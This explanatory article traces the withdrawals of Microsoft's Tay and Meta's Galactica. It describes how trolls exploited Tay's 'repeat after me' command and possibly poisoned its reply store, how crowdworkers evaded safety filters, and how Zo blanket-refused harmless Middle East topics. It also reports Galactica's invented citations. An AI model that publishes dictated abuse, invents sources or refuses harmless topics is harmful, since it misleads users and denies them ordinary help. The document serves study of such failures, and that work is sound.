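# Microsoft Tay and Meta Galactica: two public AI launches withdrawn within days

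## The two launches and what undoing a launch can mean

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline after about 16 hours, because users had drawn racist and otherwise abusive posts from it. Meta opened Galactica, an AI system for summarising and writing scientific text, to the public on 15 November 2022. It closed the public version on 17 November, after scientists had shown that Galactica wrote false text in the style of real research.

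Tay and Galactica had little in common as products. *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the apology Microsoft published two days after the launch, describes Tay as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wanted to know whether something similar would catch on in a very different culture. It chose Twitter for its large number of users and expected Tay to improve with more conversation. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported the offensive posts the morning after the launch, when the company was already working on a fix.

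Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, pointed out that nobody can read all the papers in a field any more, as one preprint server alone received an average of 516 a day in May 2022. Search engines find papers but do not synthesize them. Taylor and colleagues therefore trained Galactica on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of notes, hoping it could write reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had closed the public version so that it would not mislead people into relying on it.

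Both companies presented the closure as temporary. Microsoft wrote that it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Meta said in a statement, quoted in Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*, that it had "paused the demo for now".

Accounts differ on how long Galactica lasted. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a newsletter letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, says it closed two days after launch, as does Gizmodo, while VentureBeat and Asia Times say three. The difference depends on whether one counts elapsed time or calendar days. Every Twitter post has a number that shows when it was posted, and the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), a log of discussions among users of a proof-checking program, still has the number of the post that announced the pause. That post went up about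 47 hours after the launch post, and Galactica was open during those hours on a Tuesday, a Wednesday and part of a Thursday.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2016 | Microsoft puts Tay on Twitter and takes it offline about 16 hours later |
| 25 March 2016 | Microsoft publishes its apology |
| 30 March 2016 | Tay comes back by accident during testing; Microsoft switches it off again |
| December 2016 | Microsoft releases a successor chatbot, Zo |
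| 15 November 2022 | Meta opens Galactica to the public |
| 17 November 2022 | Meta closes the public version; the model itself stays available for download |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta releases its next language model, Llama, to researchers who apply for it |

### What Meta closed, and what it left available

Galactica is a *language model*, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Asia Times likens the training to a fill-the-blank guessing game. The program guesses the hidden continuation of a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts it slightly towards the right answer. Galactica's training text came to 106 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the program works out how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without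 checking whether the finished sentence is true.

A program that has learned only this is a *base model*. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it or add another question, since many documents are lists of questions. Chatbot makers therefore usually train a base model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Taylor and colleagues took a small step in that direction by mixing examples of tasks into Galactica's training text, where they made up about 0.4 billion of the 106 billion tokens. Tay is harder to classify because Microsoft released few details of how it worked.

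Training produces a very long list of numbers called the *weights*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines them as the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". The largest version of Galactica has 120 billion of them. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because they fit in files, and anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking its maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls a model "open-weight" when anyone may download those files freely. A maker can also choose a *gated release*, giving the files only to applicants it approves.

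A *public demo* gives people much less than published weights do. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, visitors send text and get text back, and the company can stop the service at any time. Tay worked the same way, through Twitter instead of a web page. Meta offered Galactica in both forms, and on 17 November it closed only the demo. It said the models would remain available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the paper's results, a common reason for publishing weights.

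The fault that scientists found in the demo is called *hallucination*, which means fluent text in which a model states something false or invented as fact. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects conflicting definitions of the word from several fields. Some cover any factual error by a chatbot, others require that the model make something up, and one covers text that is not invented but comes from a different source than the one the user asked about. Taylor and colleagues, writing before the demo opened, used the word for a model's tendency to blend separate pieces of information. Vice reported a typical case from Galactica, a reference to a nonexistent research paper attributed to a real scientist.

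Companies try to find such faults before the public does. One method is *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail so that its maker can fix what they find. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, calls it a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled setting and together with the developers. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats red-teaming as one phase of a wider testing process and objects to using the word for all AI testing. Microsoft wrote that it had stress-tested Tay and run user studies with varied groups, which may or may not have included people trying to break it.

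### Ending access, getting back copies, reversing effects

Suppose that on a Monday a small company launches a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot runs on the company's own computers, but the company also posts the model's weights for download so that researchers can study them. The chatbot gives double the correct dose for one common children's painkiller. A member of a parents' forum copies the answer into a post, and a school nurse prints it on a notice. By Wednesday, 400 people have downloaded the weights. At noon that day, the company learns of the mistake and switches the chatbot off.

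Switching the system off is a *withdrawal*. It ends all access, so after noon nobody can get another wrong dose from the company's computers. If the company had kept an earlier version without the fault, it could have put that one back and left the service running, which is a *rollback*. Both require the company to run the system itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer in that position can do: watch how people use the model, limit the number of requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy.

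The company has few ways to *recall* the 400 downloaded copies, meaning to get them back or disable them. It can ask the website that hosts the files to delete them, which prevents further downloads. It can also write to any downloaders whose names it knows and ask them to delete their copies. It cannot see whether they comply, and one of them may already have altered the model and built it into an app under another name. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the publication of weights as irreversible because a hosting site can remove the download but nobody can recall every copy. Real numbers can be far larger than 400. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as its example of a release that the maker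 could not reverse.

The forum post and the school notice still give the dose on Wednesday afternoon, and a parent who reads either has no reason to know that the company has withdrawn the chatbot. To reverse the effects of the launch, the company would have to publish a correction, persuade the forum and the school to remove the text, and compensate anyone who came to harm. Some readers would see the correction, but it would come too late for a child who took the double dose on Tuesday.

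That last difficulty would remain even if the company had never published the weights. There would be nothing to recall, but the notice would still hang in the school corridor. A downloaded copy that nobody ever runs, by contrast, is beyond the company's reach but harms no one.

### Withdrawal and recall in European law

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, too late to govern either launch, but its terms are useful for comparison. Under Article 3, "withdrawal" means any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". "Recall" means any measure that aims to return a system already "made available to deployers" to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use. The provider is roughly the maker, and a deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*,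 which amended Article 3 in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged.

So the law separates stopping further supply from dealing with systems that users already have. Under the Act, it is a withdrawal if the medicine company stops a reseller from offering its chatbot, and a recall if the company gets a clinic to shut down one it has installed.

The Act's terms do not quite match everyday speech, though. The Act counts disabling a system's use as recall, whereas most people would say that Microsoft withdrew Tay when it ended public access. If the medicine company cut off a clinic that reached the chatbot over the internet, that would legally be a recall, even with no copy to retrieve. The definition of recall also has gaps for downloaded weights. It covers systems in the hands of deployers, and the Act does not count people as deployers when they use a system for personal, non-professional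 purposes, so it would exclude a hobbyist with the weights on a home computer. The definitions of recall and withdrawal both concern an AI "system", while the Act separately defines a general-purpose AI "model" as something that others can build into systems. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim rather than its result, so a letter that every recipient ignores could still be a recall.

Article 3 has no term for reversing effects. The closest is its definition of a "serious incident", which lists results such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, but does not name any way of putting them right.

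### Who counts as an adversarial public

People outside the two companies exposed the faults of both systems. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". When the Galactica demo closed, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that it was no longer possible to have fun by "casually misusing it". Both descriptions come from interested parties, and the words "attack" and "misusing" pass judgement on what those people did.

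A more neutral approach starts with what users try to do. An *adversarial public* consists of users who try to make a system fail, whether to cause harm, amuse themselves or expose a fault. Someone who asks a sincere question and gets a false answer is not part of it, even if that answer later becomes the best-known example of the fault.

The definition covers people with different motives. A troll wants the bad output itself, usually to hurt or outrage others who see it. A curious tester wants to find the limits and may lose interest after finding them. An expert critic asks questions from a field they know well, checks the answers and publishes the errors as a warning. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, did this with Galactica and reported, in a thread that Vice quoted, that its answers were wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative".

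The same request for an encyclopedia article on some absurd topic could be a joke, an experiment or the start of a careful critique. The people who type it differ mostly in what they do next. If the system refuses, a troll looks for a way round the refusal, whereas a critic testing whether it would comply can record that it passed. If it complies, the troll spreads the result as it stands, and the critic publishes it with an explanation of what is wrong. Many users will not fit either description, since people can enjoy breaking a system and also believe that its maker ought to know it breaks.

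## March 2016: how Tay worked and how users made it abusive

Microsoft released few details about Tay. The best available guide to how it may have worked is XiaoIce, the company's older Chinese chatbot, about which Microsoft has published a good deal.

### XiaoIce, the chatbot Microsoft already had

XiaoIce ("Little Ice") opened in China on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) explain how they built it in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. They wanted a companion that people would keep coming back to, and they measured success by the average number of turns per conversation. They report 20 million active users for the August 2015 version and 150 million for the August 2016 version, so Microsoft's figure of 40 million for March 2016 is plausible.

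XiaoIce looked up its replies until August 2017, when the developers added a program that composes sentences. They had collected a huge store of messages from social networks, forums and the comments under news articles, each paired with the reply it received. For each user message, XiaoIce searches the store for similar messages, retrieves up to 400 of their replies, scores each one, and picks at random among those above a set score. The scoring program learned from examples that the developers had graded from 0 to 2. If a user has failed an exam, a remark that it depends on whom you compare yourself with gets 0, encouragement to try again next time gets 1, and a joke that at least the user can stop wondering about passing gets 2.

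After the launch, the developers began adding XiaoIce's own conversations to the store. By May 2018 these came to more than 30 billion pairs, and 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. A chatbot built this way can reuse a reply with other users, and it can keep reusing a bad one until someone removes it.

Zhou and colleagues therefore removed pairs with inappropriate content, personal details or spelling mistakes, and kept only replies that fitted XiaoIce's character, an affectionate and funny 18-year-old girl. To choose that character, they had sorted millions of users by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or similar behaviour. Most of the users whose conversations did not were young women. If the search found nothing suitable, or if the user's message contained something improper, XiaoIce gave an "editorial response", a line written in advance,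 such as a suggestion to change the subject.

The paper dates from December 2018, though, and at least one of these safeguards, the program that judges whether a reply fits the character, went into service only in July 2018. XiaoIce may have had cruder protection in March 2016 than the paper describes.

It is uncertain how much of this design Tay shared. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay followed XiaoIce, that Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data, and that it would record its conversations to tailor its replies to individuals. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* adds that the training material included writing by professional comedians. Microsoft gave Tay the personality of a 19-year-old girl, which was similar to XiaoIce's. But different teams built the two chatbots, and Zhou and colleagues do not mention Tay. They list the United States among XiaoIce's markets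 only from August 2016, five months after Microsoft withdrew Tay, so they apparently did not count Tay as a version of XiaoIce. Microsoft has not said whether Tay looked up its replies, composed them, or did both.

### What Microsoft had prepared for

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, signed the apology of 25 March 2016, which is still the company's main account of its preparations. Lee wrote that Microsoft had run user studies and stress tests, given Tay "a lot of filtering" and prepared for many kinds of abuse. The stress tests were meant to make conversations with Tay a positive experience. A tester with that aim would look for replies that might bore, confuse or offend an ordinary user, and might never try what a hostile user would.

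Users could see some of Tay's filtering. When they raised certain sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, Tay gave a safe, clearly prewritten answer, similar to XiaoIce's editorial responses. *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* (2016), by the BuzzFeed News reporter Alex Kantrowitz, cites sources inside Microsoft who said that Tay had some filters for vulgarity.

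WGBH (2016), a public broadcaster in Boston, carried a report that seems to contradict this. According to the report, makers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", but Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Both accounts can be true, because a list of swear words would not block a polite sentence praising a dictator, and a prepared answer about Eric Garner would not apply to other topics.

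Longer lists of blocked terms would have helped only up to a point. Zhou and colleagues observe that even a plain "Yes" from XiaoIce can cause offence, depending on the question, so a filter that checks only the reply would miss it. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst whom Fortune (2016) quoted the day after the launch, suggested a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days, even if that slowed the answers.

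### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's farewell post went up just after midnight on 24 March, according to eWeek. Tay had been online for 16 hours, which puts its launch at about eight in the morning on 23 March.

The early posts were friendly. IFLScience quotes one in which Tay said it was pleased to meet a user and added "Humans are super cool". According to the account's profile, Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. The writer Paul Ford reproduced an early exchange on his website, Ftrain. Ford asked what database Tay used, and it replied that talking with humans was its only way to learn. He then asked whether the database was SQL Server, a Microsoft product, and it replied "it is pretty addicting?"

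Other users found out that they could get Tay to post nearly anything. Kantrowitz says the abuse snowballed as more people saw the results and joined in, and as word spread on 4chan and 8chan, two message boards with many trolls. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on AI failures, a 4chan post a few hours after the launch linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

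Lee later called this a "coordinated attack". The 4chan post is good evidence that some users organised, but it does not show how many of the abusive exchanges came from people who had read it. Ford wrote that people had acted "together or separately", and an outsider could tell little more than that.

By the evening Tay had praised Hitler, attacked Jews and feminists, and spread a conspiracy theory about the 11 September 2001 attacks. It also abused people by name. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and a target of the Gamergate online harassment campaign, posted a screenshot of a sexual insult from Tay and remarked that it had taken only hours to ruin the bot.

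Microsoft's staff began deleting posts while Tay was still running. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, says that during the day they also changed Tay's ability to learn, though it relies on a single website for this. The Root's *How Social Media Turned Microsoft’s Teen Chatbot, ‘Tay,’ Into a Nazi-Loving Racist* reported that Microsoft had blocked users who sent hateful messages.

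There were also signs that people were writing some of Tay's replies. Tay gave almost identical answers to several users who brought up Gamergate, condemning it and declaring all genders equal. Late in the day it posted "i love feminism now", which IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reproduced. Some users protested the supposed censorship with the hashtag #JusticeForTay, a campaign that *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) treats as a response to real editing by the research team. The similar Gamergate answers suggest a human author, but that person may have written them before the launch, like the answer about Eric Garner. The line about feminism could as easily have come from a user who told Tay to write it.

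When Microsoft stopped Tay, the chatbot's farewell post said it needed sleep after so many conversations, and a banner on its website said it was going offline to "absorb it all". The account had by then made more than 96,000 posts in 16 hours, an average of about 100 a minute.

Tay posted about 100 times a minute, so checking each post before it went out would have required Microsoft to slow Tay down or hire a large shift of moderators. A moderator who needs five seconds to read and approve a post gets through 12 a minute, so keeping up would have taken nine people working without a pause. Deleting posts afterwards is easier, but by then readers have seen them. Microsoft has not published the share of posts that were abusive. Even if it was only one in 200, Tay posted 30 abusive messages an hour.

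Tay had made 96,000 posts when Microsoft shut it down, and the abuse had started many hours and many thousands of posts earlier. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, mistakenly writes in a primer on data poisoning that Tay began producing offensive material after 96,000 posts.

Abusive posts remained visible after the deletions. Fortune noted that screenshots of many were still circulating, and eWeek found several of the originals still on the account. The deletions made the day harder to reconstruct, because a screenshot often shows Tay's reply without the message that prompted it.

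### Where the abusive words came from

The simplest explanation for Tay's offensive posts is that users dictated them. Walker (2016) reported in the magazine Reason on the day of the shutdown that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Trolls quickly learned to follow that phrase with the most offensive things they could think of. According to The Root, which relied on a report in Quartz, many of the racist and sexist posts came about this way.

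The evidence for these posts is about as good as it can be without Microsoft's records. The user's command and Tay's reply were both public, so anyone who saw them together could check that the words matched. But they were separate posts on Twitter, and a screenshot of the reply alone looks like Tay's own statement. Many readers have probably seen Tay's posts only in such screenshots.

It is unclear why Tay repeated what users told it to. The article in the AI Incident Database says Microsoft built the function in. Others at the time thought Tay might have picked up the behaviour from its data, since people sometimes repeat each other's words as a game. Microsoft has not confirmed either explanation. If the function was built in, someone must have decided that a chatbot should publish strangers' sentences under its own name. The filters evidently did not catch the abusive messages that came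 through.

Users did not dictate all of Tay's abusive replies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up", which the question had not suggested, and added a picture of clapping hands. Tay also captioned photographs that users sent. It put the words "swag alert" on a picture of a Nazi leader, a caption that would be harmless on a picture of someone's new jacket.

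A second explanation is that Tay stored what users wrote and reused it with other people. Ford thought at the time that Tay copied pieces of its conversations into a stock of phrases and rearranged them, and that users realised they could feed it lines it would later repeat to strangers. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* likewise says that Tay at first parroted its users and later generated offensive posts of its own. This explanation is plausible because, by 2018, XiaoIce drew most of its replies from its own earlier conversations.

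Still, Ford was inferring the mechanism from the outside, and Microsoft had announced something narrower. It promised to record conversations so that Tay could suit its replies to each user, and the website said that the experience would become "more personalized for you". A program can remember that one user likes football without passing that user's sentences on to anyone else. The Microsoft researcher Kati London, whom Kantrowitz interviewed before the release, said that Tay got smarter the more you talked to it, which is compatible with either design.

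The third possibility is that Tay learned abusive language before it went online. Microsoft had trained it on public text and comedians' material. Public text contains plenty of prejudice, which anonymising does not remove.

The original data need not have contained anything hateful. For example, someone in a forum might have asked a friend whether an embarrassing story about him had really happened, and the friend answered that it was made up. Any filter would keep that question and answer. Years later, a user asks a chatbot that has stored them whether the Holocaust really happened. If the search matches the form of the question and gives too little weight to its subject, the chatbot repeats the friend's answer word for word and denies the Holocaust. In Ford's exchange about the database, Tay's reply, "It is pretty addicting?", would have been reasonable for many questions but not for that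 one, which suggests that Tay often did match loosely.

The reply about the Holocaust therefore fits two explanations equally well. Tay may have used an innocent phrase from its pre-launch data in the wrong context, or it may have repeated words a troll had sent it earlier that day. Microsoft's records might show which explanation is correct, but the company has not published them.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that users dictated many of the abusive posts and that the rest arose some other way. The caption on the Nazi leader's photograph seems to have come from material Tay had from the start, because a troll planting a phrase would be unlikely to choose that one. Witnesses reported seeing Tay reuse users' messages, but apparently no published case traces an abusive sentence from one user's message to Tay's reply to another.

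### Whether Tay learned racism in a day

In the popular version of the story, Tay started out innocent and learned to be racist in less than 24 hours. Microsoft's first public statement, quoted by Snopes (2016), encouraged this reading: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". By Thursday 24 March, a spokesperson was telling eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday, Lee wrote that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability".

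These descriptions mean different things. The first describes a system that worked as intended but learned from unpleasant users. The other two suggest that people misused a feature or found a fault, and the repeat function would fit either very well. But Lee did not name the vulnerability, and elsewhere in the apology he wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which again suggests learning. The BBC's *Tay* presents his explanation as meaning that Tay's views came from nurture, not nature.

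"Learn" has a weaker and a stronger sense here. A program that only repeats a sentence on command has learned in neither sense. A program that stores the sentence and uses it again later has learned in the weaker sense, although it still chooses replies in the same way. In the stronger sense, which is the usual one for language models, further training adjusts the model's weights, which changes its behaviour even on questions nobody has asked before.

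A day is enough time for the weak kind. If Tay searched a store of past exchanges, a new pair could affect its replies as soon as it entered the store, and a small number of pairs would be enough. In a hypothetical example, a store holds 10 million pairs, but only 20 mention some sensitive subject because the developers have filtered out the others. Trolls then add 480 hostile pairs on that subject in a morning. This increases the store by less than 0.005%, but 480 of the 500 pairs on the subject are now theirs, and a user who asks about it will most likely get one of them. The chatbot's replies on that subject could therefore change within hours, while its replies about music stayed normal.

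Nothing in the public record shows that Tay's weights changed during those 16 hours. They may have, since Microsoft expected Tay to improve through conversation. But Microsoft could also have meant that Tay would store more text to draw on, or that engineers would later train better versions on the recorded conversations.

Tay's posts do not suggest that it had arrived at an ideology. On the same day, it said that it hated feminists and that it loved feminism. A person who did that would have changed their mind, but a program that assembles replies from what different people have written, or repeats whatever they dictate, can contradict itself without holding either view. New America makes a related point when it calls Tay's intelligence "profoundly inhuman" despite its fluent answers.

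Users got Tay to publish racist text within hours of its launch, and some of this text may have stayed in the system and shaped its later replies.

### Tay as a case of data poisoning

In computer security, Tay has become a standard example of *data poisoning*, an attack that corrupts the data a system learns from. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, used Tay to show that such attacks were more than "an academic exercise". *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) still cites Tay as a case of deliberately poisoned training data. INSS puts Tay first among four representative cases.

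The most detailed classification comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry divides the case into steps, starting with the attackers' access to Tay through Twitter. Tay used its conversations with users as training data, so the attackers sent it racist and offensive language, with the help of the "repeat after me" command, until that language made up a large part of the data. Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users.

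The repeat command could have helped users poison Tay if Tay, like XiaoIce, reused its own past replies. In such a system, an insult that only a user had typed might never become a reply. Once the chatbot had repeated it, the insult would be one of its own past replies, and the search could find it. This would make sense of MITRE's account, which otherwise seems odd because the command takes effect immediately and works just as well on a chatbot that forgets everything afterwards. It is not known whether Tay worked this way.

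Whether Tay was poisoned also depends on the definition of poisoning. NIST says that poisoning attacks take place "in the training phase". In its example, which closely resembles Tay, an attacker slips so much bad language into conversation records that a chatbot treats it as normal speech and uses it with customers. Posts that Tay reused from earlier users would fit this definition if adding to a store during operation counts as training. Posts that users dictated would not, since no data needed to change. An old phrase used in the wrong place would not fit either, because nobody corrupted the data, and the user who asked the question may not have been hostile.

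INSS describes Tay as having a "real-time learning mechanism" but also says that Microsoft never disclosed the technical nature of the vulnerability, so the classification rests on an inference about the most important step. Another of INSS's four cases has stronger evidence. In a 2018 study, researchers altered the training data of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the doses for 75% of patients changed, by 93% on average. The researchers had the data and could compare the model's predictions before and after, which nobody outside Microsoft has been able to do with Tay.

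Later accounts have tended to repeat the poisoning story without testing it, sometimes with small errors. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations* states as fact that Tay trained on users' abusive messages. Its list of Tay's well-known offensive replies includes a post about smoking cannabis in front of the police, but that post dates from Tay's accidental return on 30 March, as Meyer (2016) reported that morning in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*.

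The label would have made a practical difference to anyone repairing Tay. If dictation was the whole problem, Microsoft could have removed one command and put Tay back online the same day. If users' text had entered the store, engineers would also have had to find and delete it among tens of thousands of conversations, or restore a copy of the data from before the launch. If some of the worst replies came from harmless phrases, neither repair would have been enough, because the next user to ask about the Holocaust might have received the same answer.

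## 2016 to 2022: Tay's accidental return, its successor and safer chatbots

### The accidental return

Tay started posting again on the morning of 30 March 2016, five days after the apology. Microsoft told reporters that it had switched Tay on by mistake while testing it, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016).

According to The Independent's *TayTweets*, Tay's account became public again and soon began repeating one sentence, "You are too fast, please take a rest". It then posted that it was smoking cannabis in front of the police. After Tay made a few posts with swear words, Microsoft set the account to private, which hid everything on it from the public.

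Tay posted the same sentence several times a second, and Meyer reported that it took over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Tay addressed its posts to its own account as well as other people's, so each post was also a new message for it to answer. The wording looks like a line prepared for users who write too quickly. If so, a safeguard caused the loop, because each time Tay told a sender to slow down, it also sent itself another message.

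Microsoft had ended public access to Tay on 24 March but kept the program, the Twitter account and its followers. The program could evidently still post to the account, so one mistake in a test was enough to show Tay's tweets again to everyone who had followed it the week before. Engineers could have tested Tay on a private account with no followers, or revoked its permission to post until the repairs were finished. Microsoft has not explained what went wrong.

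Microsoft had a reason to keep Tay in working order, because it could not repair a program it had deleted. Tay still ran only on Microsoft's computers, so the company could stop it a second time.

### What outlasted Tay

Screenshots of the March posts kept circulating after Microsoft made the account private, and The Verge, a technology news site, had published images of the loop. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, the first chapter of a textbook on the security of language models, collects headlines from the original launch, including "Microsoft Shuts Down AI Chatbot After it Turned into a Nazi" from CBS News. The textbook came out after ChatGPT and describes Tay as "ancient internet lore", but it opens with the case.

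Tay's name became shorthand for a chatbot that turns abusive. When a South Korean chatbot insulted minorities in January 2021, a news report in the AI Incident Database introduced the problem by comparing the chatbot to Tay. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, later launched several chatbots of its own, including one with Tay's name and profile picture.

Microsoft had promised to bring Tay back once it could better anticipate malicious intent, but it never did and made no visible attempt to. A few hours after Tay's accidental return, however, it presented software developers with "conversation as a platform", a plan for many different bots. By the end of the year it had released another chatbot for young people under a new name.

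### Zo and the limits of avoiding topics

Microsoft launched Zo, Tay's successor, on the messaging app Kik in December 2016 and later brought it to Facebook Messenger, Skype, Twitter and other services. Starting on Kik was less risky for Microsoft than starting on Twitter, because only one person sees a bad reply in a private chat unless that person publishes it. Microsoft also programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

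In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a reporter. Neowin, a technology news site, printed more of the conversation. The reporter first typed "Sarah palin", and Zo declined to discuss politics because people say awful things about it. The reporter then asked what Zo thought about healthcare, and Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent."

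The word "it" in that answer refers to nothing in the conversation. Someone probably wrote the sentence in a discussion about Islam, and Zo retrieved it in the wrong place. Tay's answer about the Holocaust may have arisen the same way. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Zo's personality came from public conversations and some private chats, so its data could easily have included such sentences. A filter would have found no religious term in the question about healthcare, and a simple list of blocked words might have missed the one in the answer because "Quran" was misspelled.

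Zo, which used the same core technology as Tay, gave an offensive answer to an ordinary question. Microsoft had blamed a coordinated attack for Tay's behavior, but said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. The company called offensive replies rare, said it had acted to prevent them, and kept Zo running. The objection it gave to such replies was that they would not encourage people to keep chatting.

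A year later, Zo drew the opposite complaint. In a Quartz article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who had checked on Zo for more than a year, wrote that the chatbot refused any conversation that mentioned the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, whether the remark was hostile, neutral or friendly, but would talk about Christianity. A teenager who told Zo about a family holiday in the Middle East could therefore get the same rebuff as someone trying to insult Arabs.

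Both faults arise when a filter checks for words regardless of context. Adding words to the list blocks more offensive replies but also more harmless conversations. Blocking the word "Quran" affects Muslims most, because they mention it most often in everyday conversation. Critics raised the same objection to Meta's filter on the Galactica demo in 2022.

Microsoft closed Zo in stages between March and September 2019, one service at a time.

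### What Microsoft said it had changed

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Tay had strongly influenced the company's work on AI and taught it to take accountability. In July 2019 Diana Kelley, a senior cybersecurity manager at Microsoft, said that learning from Tay had expanded the team's knowledge. In these statements, neither of them named a test, rule or safeguard that Microsoft introduced because of Tay.

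Zo is better evidence that Microsoft changed its approach after Tay, because it started on a private messaging app and avoided whole subjects. Both choices would have limited the damage in March 2016. XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot, also gained new safeguards by 2018, although its developers do not connect them with Tay. Microsoft repaired Zo without taking it offline, which may reflect a new policy or the fact that Zo's offence was much smaller than Tay's. None of this shows whether Microsoft had begun to test its chatbots the way a hostile user would, a question that came up again with Bing Chat in 2023.

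### Tay becomes a design problem

Outside Microsoft, researchers began to treat abuse as a normal part of how people use chatbots. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky argued that anyone who releases a system that learns from its users has to expect attacks and plan for them, according to the summary in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020).

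Some of the evidence that people abuse chatbots predates Tay. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people swore almost 30 times as much at the chatbot Cleverbot as at other people. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimate that 5% to 30% of the messages people send to chatbots are abusive. If only 5% of the messages behind Tay's 96,000 posts had been abusive, Tay would have received 4,800 abusive messages in 16 hours, even without a campaign on 4chan.

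Dinan and colleagues also named a type of failure after Tay, the "Instigator (Tay) effect", in which a system produces harmful content itself. Their example is Tay's post that it hated feminists. In the "Yea-sayer (Eliza) effect", a system agrees with a harmful message or answers it badly. This effect is named after ELIZA, an early chatbot that reflected people's own words back to them. In the example, a tester wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo replied "Heck women:(". In the "Impostor effect", a system gives unsafe advice where someone could get hurt. A person taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that it was safe to drink until then.

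Tay only partly fits the instigator effect, which is named after it. Its answer about the Holocaust was harmful only because of the question, and Dinan and colleagues associate that dependence on context with the yea-sayer effect. They think that better data and modelling choices may fix the instigator effect, but that a system can avoid the yea-sayer effect only if it recognises what the conversation is about.

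The paper's larger purpose was to help researchers decide whether and how to release a chatbot. It came with automatic checks, which Dinan and colleagues warned could find particular errors but never prove that a system had none. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) adopted the three categories and gave Tay as one of the first and best-known examples of an instigator.

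### Paying people to break chatbots

Several teams hired crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to attack their systems before the public could. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a filter on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to separate offensive messages from safe ones. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the filter would pass as safe. They could earn up to five points per round, with two tries for each point. The researchers retrained the filter on 1,000 of the successful messages and repeated the process.

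In the first round, workers scored 4.56 out of 5 on average, so the original filter offered almost no protection against someone trying to get past it. Their average fell to 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. When workers wrote offensive messages with no program to beat, about 18% of the messages contained profanity. In the three adversarial rounds, less than 3% did, as workers turned to negation, figures of speech and allusions instead.

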